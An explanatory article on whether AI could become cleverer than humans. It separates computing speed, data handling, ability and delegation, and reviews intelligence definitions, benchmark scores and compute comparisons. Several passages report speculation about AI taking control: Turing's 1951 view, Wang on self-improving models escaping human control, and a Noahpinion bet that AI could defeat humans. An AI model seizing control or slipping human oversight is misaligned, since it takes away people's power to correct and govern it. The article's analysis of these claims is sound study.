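# Whether AI could become cleverer than humans: speed, data, ability and what people delegate

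## The question and its four parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as reading, calculating, planning, writing and deciding. Since the first computers, people have asked whether such machines could become cleverer than humans. The question has four parts: how fast a machine computes, how much information it can take in, how well it does mental work, and which tasks and decisions people hand over to it. A machine can compute far faster and take in far more information than any human and still do most mental work badly. The fourth part describes what people do rather than a property of the machine.

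### Two claims from November 2026

On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke at the opening of Adipec, an energy industry conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that AI had begun the year mostly behind "our smartest scientists" and had since become "mostly smarter" than they are. The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026) takes "our" to mean the world's scientists, though he could have meant OpenAI's. Altman also said that in the same months AI had gone from mostly failing at white-collar jobs to managing "a lot of parts" of them, a claim that Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quotes more fully. He added that people must stay in control of the future and that there "should not be a handoff to AI".

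Altman's evidence came from mathematics. He said OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems that carry a prize of $1 million each, by running 10,000 agents (programs that work through a long task largely by themselves) for about four days on an unreleased GPT model. The National could not immediately verify this. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, is sceptical and recalls that OpenAI was widely mocked in 2025 for advertising its GPT-5 model as having "PhD-level" intelligence. He grants that the company's announced solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, gave that earlier claim some support. But even a sound proof is evidence only about mathematics, while Altman's claim was about scientists, most of whom mainly do other kinds of work. The National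 reports no test in which scientists and models did the same work. Altman was also there on business, as OpenAI had just announced agreements with the state oil company Adnoc and the technology group G42.

Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, went further in a post on X on 22 November, writing that "superintelligence is arriving". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest.

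Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, sets out Wang's argument, which starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 did extremely well on the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Wang wrote that the hardest AIME problems demand more intellect than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. So if models that could solve them still failed at ordinary jobs, they had to lack something other than intelligence, such as knowledge of the field, context or practical connections. Over the next two years developers supplied much of what was missing, and models became strong at programming, cybersecurity and long tasks. Then, days before the post, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, which other mathematicians were still checking. Wang thinks this may be the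 most demanding problem people have ever devised, and he applies the same reasoning to it. He concludes that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he seems to mean the software and connections that give a model access to the data and tools it needs.

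He then argues that AI research is easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will automate it and improve themselves. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it. But he calls it "lazy thinking" to treat that outcome as inevitable, and he doesn't want a "handover" of society to AI.

Wang's conclusion about every field rests mainly on a school mathematics contest and a single mathematical proof. He infers from the hardest problem to all the easier ones, which works only if all mental work can be ranked on one scale of difficulty, and that is doubtful. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, also argues that superintelligence has arrived, but it calls the intelligence of AI "jagged", ahead of people on many tasks and behind on some. It adds that jaggedness is not unique to machines,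 since chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Wang also has an interest in the matter, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, largely for AI. However, Meta's own Muse models trail their competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, so Wang was praising another company's product, which counts a little in his favour. He wants the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on it.

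The inference from cleverness to control is much older than either company. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, made it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible. Once they had started, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other, so at some stage people would have to expect them to take control. He reached this conclusion without supposing that people would hand anything over to the machines. But in *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951, he considered machines that think better than people while people keep them subservient, for instance by switching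 off the power at the right moments. Humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species, he said, but they would remain in charge.

### How an AI system is made and used

Altman and Wang were both talking about systems built around a language model, which is a very large mathematical formula. The model takes in text as numbers, transforms them using billions of adjustable values, and produces a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word, so 100,000 tokens are roughly 75,000 words, or one novel. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that average use per person worldwide is now about 100,000 tokens a month, and about 500 billion for the heaviest user.

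Training sets the adjustable values, which start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software gives the model a stretch of existing text, compares its prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the values slightly to make that token more likely. This is meant to reduce the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for 100%. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks whose results software can check, such as mathematics problems or programming, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Developers also train models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

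Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and run a model. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each value the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion values performs about 200 billion operations per token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token of training text.

After training, the values normally stay fixed. To answer a user's request, the model produces one token, the software adds it to the text and runs the model again, and this repeats until the answer is complete. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, for example 200,000 tokens. Text outside it doesn't affect the next token unless the software fetches the relevant part and puts it back in.

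Much of what a model can do in the world depends on that software. By itself a model only produces text, but the text may contain a command, such as a web search or a line of code. The software can carry out the command, add the result to the context window and run the model again. An agent is a system that repeats this loop many times, with little or no human input between steps. Altman's 10,000 agents would be 10,000 such loops running at once. What an agent can access or change depends on the accounts, passwords and permissions that somebody has connected to the loop. It therefore helps to use "model" for the trained formula alone and "AI system" for the model together with its software, tools and access.

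A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The AIME is a convenient benchmark because its fifteen answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a simple program can mark. The score is the share of questions a system gets right. It usually leaves out how long the system took and how much it cost, and it does not measure whether people should let the system make decisions.

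### Computing speed, data handling, ability and delegation

Computing speed is the number of operations a system completes in a given time. Data handling is how much information it can learn from, use at once and share between copies. Ability is how well it performs a stated range of mental tasks, by whatever means; people disagree about which range counts as "intelligence". Delegation means giving a system a task and some discretion over how to do it. The system often also gets some authority, meaning the power to make a decision take effect. That power differs from the ability to decide well. The right to decide can also differ from actual control.

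People used to treat speed, data and ability as one thing. Noahpinion points out that a hundred years ago, calculating speed and memory would have counted as intelligence. Once computers had far more of both than any person, people began using the word for whatever machines still could not do. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s by working out how to reduce it to a very large number of cases, then using a computer's speed to check them.

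Altman's talk covers all four parts. "Smarter" is a claim about ability. His example depends heavily on speed and numbers, since 10,000 agents working for four days make 40,000 agent-days, or about 110 years of unbroken work for one agent. The agents also collaborated, with "no hierarchy", and passing results between copies is data handling. If the proof is right, the agents together did something that no mathematician had managed, which counts as ability if the definition ignores means. That would not show how one agent compares with one scientist who has the same week to work in. The demand that there be no handoff is about delegation, and a proof could not settle it.

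Wang's list of gaps needs similar sorting. Know-how is part of ability on the definition above, so a system that does not know how chemists get a difficult reaction to work is worse at chemistry, however good it is at number theory. "No longer intelligence" can therefore be true only if intelligence means something narrower, like raw reasoning power. Plumbing is partly data handling, because the right records have to get into the context window, and partly delegation, because somebody has to grant access. Experimentation takes time in a laboratory or a market, and faster chips do not make cells grow sooner. Some of Wang's readers responded by discussing delegation, although the evidence in the post was about ability. Lichtenberg reports that Jon Favreau, once President Obama's director of speechwriting, replied that elected politicians should stop the AI companies from handing over control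 of humanity.

An invented example shows how each part can change while the others stay the same. A firm receives 200 invoices a month, 20 of which contain a mistake, and uses an AI system to check them. A clerk reads the system's results and pays the invoices. The firm then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Tokens per second | Context window (tokens) | Mistakes caught, of 20 | Who sends the payment |
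|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 200,000 | 16 | Clerk |
| Faster chips | 500 | 200,000 | 16 | Clerk |
| Larger context window | 50 | 1,000,000 | 16 | Clerk |
| Better training | 50 | 200,000 | 19 | Clerk |
| Permission to send payments | 50 | 200,000 | 16 | AI system |

Faster chips produce the same 500-token verdict in one second instead of ten. At 800 tokens an invoice, the larger window holds six months of invoices instead of one, but this doesn't help the model catch a mistake that is plain from a single invoice, such as a wrong sum. Better training raises the number of faulty invoices it catches from 16 to 19, at the old speed. Giving the original model permission to pay changes none of its parameters, and it misses the same four invoices, but the money now leaves the account without a check by a clerk, who might have noticed the mistakes.

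Real changes are rarely this separate. A system that can see six months of invoices could spot a bill that a supplier had sent twice, and the firm could use the time saved by faster chips to check every invoice a second time. Better speed and data handling would then improve the system's ability to catch mistakes. The firm can still grant permission to a system that catches 16 of the 20 mistakes or refuse it to one that catches them all. It changes permission in its bank account settings, without a new model.

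The largest version of the question, whether AI could take control of the Earth, may also depend on more than mental ability. The Noahpinion essay contains a bet that AI could already defeat humans and take control if it had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and automation of the whole chain that produces AI. The bet is a guess, and its author admits he may be wrong. But only long-term memory is part of the AI's mental ability, and people would have to build or grant most of the rest.

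## What it would mean to be cleverer than a human

The definition of ability above doesn't specify which mental tasks count or how to combine results from different tasks. Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an explainer for the general public, describes two common ideas of intelligence, one as achieving goals in many kinds of environment and the other as having a group of traits such as reasoning, planning and learning. Psychologists and AI researchers have developed such ideas in much more detail. Four of their definitions matter most here, and the same machine can be ahead of people by one definition and behind by another.

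### The general factor in human tests

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist of the early twentieth century, built a theory on the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Somebody with a large vocabulary is also likelier than average to be good at continuing a pattern of shapes. Spearman called the common element the g factor, where g stands for general intelligence. In the simplest version, a person's score on test $i$ is

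$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $g$ is the person's general ability, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_i$ is whatever is specific to that test, including luck. If all scores are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to $g$, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Psychologists infer the loadings from the correlations and then estimate each person's $g$, where a higher $g$ means a cleverer person.

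An IQ score ranks a person within a group. Test makers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is higher than about 98% of the group's scores. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argue that ranking within a group works poorly for machines, because some machines may be many orders of magnitude ahead of others and the group changes with every advance in technology. IQ testing also relies on the assumption that the test taker isn't a collection of programs written for IQ questions. Legg and Hutter cite a computer program from 2003 that could pass such tests, but such a program may be nearly useless at anything else.

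The correlations between abilities hold for people, but not necessarily for machines. A pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic doesn't predict its vocabulary. Language models may have a general factor of their own, since *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the capabilities of various AI systems correlated strongly with the compute used in their initial training. But a factor that ranks models against each other would not put them on the same scale as people.

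### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit anything from a fly to a supercomputer. They collected psychologists' definitions and found a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, including a person or a chess program. In each round the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then chooses an action.

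In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing zero earns 25. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or problem fits this scheme. Their measure of intelligence is

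$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
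- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\sum$ adds up the weighted rewards, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward the same preference. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58.

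Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the last was chess. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A perfect chess program that earned nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A simple learner that earned half the reward in the two easy environments and none at chess would score 0.078, or 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

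Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, and the main obstacle is $K$. The length of any program that describes an environment is an upper limit on the environment's complexity. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. A program still running after a year might stop tomorrow and turn out to be a shorter description. Legg and Hutter suggest instead testing agents on a random sample of environments, using a complexity measure that a computer can calculate. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building such a test is not straightforward.

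The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Switching machines changes every weight by at most a fixed factor, but this can be enough to reverse the order of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One odd effect of the weighting is that complex environments count for almost nothing. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the equivalent of 125 characters of plain text, has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, which is a decimal point followed by 301 zeros before the first other digit. A building site surely takes more bits than that to describe, so running one well would add practically nothing to an agent's total, though an agent that copes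 with many simple environments might well cope with building sites too.

By this definition, a machine is cleverer than a human if its $\Upsilon$ is higher, but nobody knows the human value. Legg and Hutter wonder whether it is very high compared with that of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

### Efficiency at learning

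Developers can produce high skill without much intelligence, by building in knowledge or by giving a system unlimited practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, therefore defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to allow for priors (what the system had built in), experience (how much practice it needed) and generalization difficulty (how far the test departs from the practice). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to learn it.

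Suppose two players reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. If they started with equal priors, the player who needed 50 games is far more intelligent under Chollet's definition, even though the two now play equally well. Legg and Hutter's formula also rewards fast learning to some extent, but doesn't account for how much computing an agent uses. They point out that nobody would call a rat with human-level problem-solving more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

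On Chollet's definition, a model that became good at law by training on trillions of tokens is less intelligent than a student who read for a few years, even if the model gives better advice. This definition is useful to a researcher who wants to know how a system will cope with unfamiliar work, but a client choosing a legal adviser cares about the advice. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word, which seems right. The comparison also has to account for human priors, which evolution had a very long time to build in. Chollet's answer is to test machines and people on tasks that need only similar basic knowledge. His ideas led to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions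 a system needs as well as whether it finishes.

### Matching a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for roughly human-level AI, as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental skills. They took the skills from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom. There are more than 80 narrow abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

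The framework covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. To test long-term memory storage, a tester might ask the model to recall a grocery list from earlier in the day. To check for invented facts, a tester might ask about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues used the framework to score two OpenAI models.

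| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

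Neither model is current. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed these two totals in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores that November, so newer models seem to have no official result.

The total is a poor measure of whether a system is cleverer than a human, because each ability is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10. A score of 100% means that a system has caught up with humans in every ability, and a system far ahead of everyone in several fields can still score 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the AIs of 2025 were narrower than well-educated people but far smarter on some tasks.

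They also admit that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a range of averages that penalise low scores more heavily, which reduces GPT-5's score to about 24%. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

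*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with using a list of abilities that psychologists fixed beforehand, so nobody can shorten it to favour a particular model. The paper also notes that the list covers many fields but doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions, the ability Chollet cares about most. The list leaves out autonomous action too, so a system could score 100% without ever starting a task by itself.

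### Superintelligence and its three forms

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires much more than matching an educated adult. A system must outperform humans in nearly every domain of interest, so one that only does mathematics doesn't qualify, however good it is. But the definition doesn't specify how large the lead must be or who decides which domains are of interest.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, none of which need be remarkable, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution at very general work. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks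 much better, in something like the way people think better than other animals. Greater speed alone would not produce this kind of improvement. For example, thinking 10,000 times faster would not enable a dog to prove a theorem.

The forms differ in what they can do at first, although Bostrom expects that any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Altman's 10,000 agents most resemble the collective form, though they also benefited from speed. But they worked on a single mathematical problem, and Bostrom requires ability across many domains.

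### Why abilities form only a partial order

If a system is at least as good as a person at every task and better at some, it is ahead overall however the tasks are weighted. If each is better at some tasks, the ranking depends on the weights. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because not every pair can be ranked. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes the AI of 2026 as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, which would leave it unranked against most professionals.

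We could score a hypothetical AI system and a hypothetical person from 0 to 100 on writing mathematical proofs, coding and running a building site.

| | Proofs | Coding | Building site | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68 | 56 |
| Person | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 65 |

The system leads by 68 to 60 when the tasks count equally. When the building site counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the person leads by 65 to 56. Their scores are equal when the site's weight is about 41%. A software company and a construction firm would choose different weights, and neither would be mistaken about intelligence. If a job needs all three skills and fails if any one fails, the lowest score matters most, and the person leads by 40 to 20. An employer who can use both would give the site to the person and the rest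 to the system, for an average of 88.

All these averages depend on the assumption that ten points mean the same in every column, which is hard to justify. If the tester replaced the proof scores with ranks among professional mathematicians, the averages would change even though neither party had got better or worse at anything.

The result depends just as much on which humans are in the comparison. The scores below are also invented.

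| Compared with | Proofs | Coding | Building site | Where the system (95, 90, 20) stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 5 | 5 | 15 | Ahead on all three |
| Best expert in each task | 90 | 95 | 98 | Ahead on proofs only |
| Team of experts with tools | 97 | 98 | 99 | Behind on all three |
| Humanity's best work so far | 100 | 100 | 100 | Behind on all three |

The median adult has never written a proof or a program, so a system can easily beat one at those tasks. The "best expert" is three different people, and no single human has all of those scores. A team's result depends on its tools. If these include the AI system itself, the team should do at least as well as the system alone, provided its members know when to rely on it. To do better than humanity as a whole on proofs, a system has to prove something that nobody has proved before.

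Altman compared AI with the smartest scientists, and Bostrom similarly compares it with the best human minds. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly excluded the combined knowledge of all people. They could therefore disagree about whether the same system is cleverer than a human, and each be correct by their own standard.

### The objections of Kelly and Vallor

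Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do, but this doesn't make it smarter or less smart than they are.

The building-site example already allows for most of Kelly's objection. But a partial order still ranks some pairs, and even an unranked pair can be very unequal in practice. Chimpanzees' better working memory has not stopped humans from deciding how much forest they keep. A system that did better than people at engineering, finance, negotiation and planning would change who earns money and who wins conflicts, even if it was very bad at finding acorns. Kelly's objection is a good one against inferring general superiority from a single result, as Wang did from the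 Riemann hypothesis. It is much weaker against the claim that machines could become better at most of the tasks on which income, security and power depend. Anyone who makes that claim has to name the tasks, but then doesn't need a single scale.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". She recounts an exchange at a September 2023 conference with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. She asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She argues that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system, and that calling the machine superhuman teaches people to think less of their own agency.

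She is right that the word suggests something more than a human in every respect. "Better than people at these tasks" would be more accurate and would lose nothing. But her argument doesn't change the practical consequences, and she accepts that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous and needs better governance. People can lose jobs or wars to a machine whether or not it feels anything. Her objection is strongest where people care about who does something as well as how well it is done. Hendrycks and colleagues include some social skills in their tests, such as working out what another person knows, but someone could score well on those and still be a poor friend because they don't care about you.

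Whether a system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question from how able it is. Consciousness bears on whether people could wrong a machine. A test of ability measures only what the machine gets done, so a high score alone would not show that it is conscious. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness matters to their measure only if it affects performance, in which case the measure already includes that effect. Consciousness and ability might still go together in practice, since *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* notes that several theories about the function of consciousness imply specific mental abilities.

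Understanding is closer to ability. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. Searle concluded that a system can give all the right answers and understand nothing. Legg and Hutter reply that if the answers are the same in every situation, the missing understanding makes no practical difference. Real systems seldom give the right answers in every situation, and a lack of understanding often shows. A pupil who has memorised the answers to a worksheet fails when the teacher changes the numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI, which is to rephrase the test questions in case a developer has trained the model on them.

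## What computing speed adds

By some measures computers are millions of times faster than brains, which people often cite as a reason to expect machines to outthink humans. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the usual figures. A neuron fires up to about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through at least two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at up to 120 metres a second, and light travels 2.5 million times faster than that.

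### Brains and chips

These ratios leave out how much each part does and how many parts work at once. A processor cycle advances a calculation by one small step. When a neuron fires, it sends a signal through thousands of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons working in parallel.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to do what the brain does. One of his methods assumes that the brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses and that each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. Taking his other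 methods into account, Carlsmith thinks $10^{15}$ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed.

Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Even within the narrower range of estimates, that could be anywhere from 1% of the brain's capacity to 100 times as much. Carlsmith also stresses that his estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to write.

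In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured human speed by what people do. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Calculations for people who memorise a Rubik's cube and solve it blindfolded, or who play fast video games, give similar results, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces roughly 200 characters a second, so by this measure it is 20 times as fast as the typist. The comparison is rough because the typed text leaves out a good deal of the typist's thinking.

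At 200 billion operations per token, $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough for 5,000 tokens. The chip writes a single text much more slowly because a model produces tokens one after another, and for each one the chip has to fetch the model's values from memory again. If 100 billion values take up 100 billion bytes, an H200, which reads about 4.8 trillion bytes a second, can fetch them 48 times a second. Each time, it can use them on a hundred other texts at once. The chip can therefore write 100 texts at 48 tokens a second much more easily than one text at 4,800.

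### Finishing sooner, running copies and searching

Developers can use extra speed to finish the same thinking sooner, run more copies of a system, or have it examine more options before it answers. Finishing sooner can make an answer far more useful, even though the answer itself is no better. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes 48 hours to compute, but a computer ten times faster would produce the same forecast in under five hours, in time for people to act on it.

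Copies help most when the work divides neatly, as when a thousand copies each read a different contract. If they all judge the same question, the gain depends on whether they make different mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a study in which nine model judges shared so many errors that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If the errors of any two judges have the same correlation $\rho$, a common formula for the value of $n$ judges is

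$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With nine judges worth two, $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that correlation even a million judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones.

Chess shows how quickly searching more options becomes expensive. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking $d$ half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one move by one player, means examining about $35^d$ positions. A computer that becomes $s$ times faster can therefore look further ahead by

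$$\Delta d = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 35}$$

For $s = 1{,}000$ this is 1.94, or about two half-moves. At a million positions a second, an exhaustive search of four half-moves takes 1.5 seconds and one of six takes 31 minutes. At a billion positions a second, a search of six half-moves takes 1.8 seconds, but one of eight takes 38 minutes. Real chess programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice of move. At best this reduces the 35 to its square root, about 6, and the thousandfold speed-up then adds four half-moves instead of two.

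### What chess programs showed about judgement

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

| | AlphaZero | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
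| Positions examined per second | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Games won, of 1,000 | 155 | 6 |

The other 839 games were draws. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as its opponent and still won the match easily. Its neural network estimated who was likely to win from a position and which moves were worth examining, so it could ignore most of the 35 possible moves.

AlphaZero's win depended on computing speed as well as judgement. Its network needed far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish, and it ran on four special chips that Stockfish didn't use. It also developed that judgement through speed, playing 44 million training games in nine hours on thousands of chips. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

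*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that plays chess without explicit search. It rates each legal move and plays the best one, without working through the opponent's replies. The network learned from ten million games, in which the chess program Stockfish had rated about 15 billion possible moves. It reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though only about 2300 against other programs. But its training relied on a huge search done beforehand, in which Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each rating, or about 24 years in all.

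These programs are now outdated, and Stockfish has used a neural network since 2020 while still searching very fast. Speed alone did little to help the older Stockfish against an opponent with better judgement. But a developer with fast computers can also use them to train a program to have better judgement.

### Thinking time in language models

Inference-time compute is the calculation a model does while answering a request, rather than during training. A model can use more of it by writing a long chain of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, checks it and perhaps starts again. Developers can also have the model answer the same question many times, then choose an answer by vote or with a second model that scores the attempts.

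OpenAI's o1, the company's first model of this type, solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. When ARC Prize tested the later model o3 on its puzzles in December 2024, using 172 times as much compute raised the score from 76% to 88%. In each case, a tenfold increase in attempts or compute added about five or six percentage points.

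Much depends on whether something can recognise a right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 1,000. A system with a reliable checker can keep the successful attempt and discard the rest. Without one, it may produce the right answer but be unable to identify it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let a model try to fix software faults up to 250 times, and the share of faults with at least one successful fix rose from 16% to 56%. On problems without an automatic checker, picking the most common answer improved results little beyond a few hundred attempts.

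Extra hours also help only if the system uses them well. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite tests in which agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts at AI research tasks when time was short, but worse when there was plenty. They found no later results for those tests, so the finding may not hold for newer agents.

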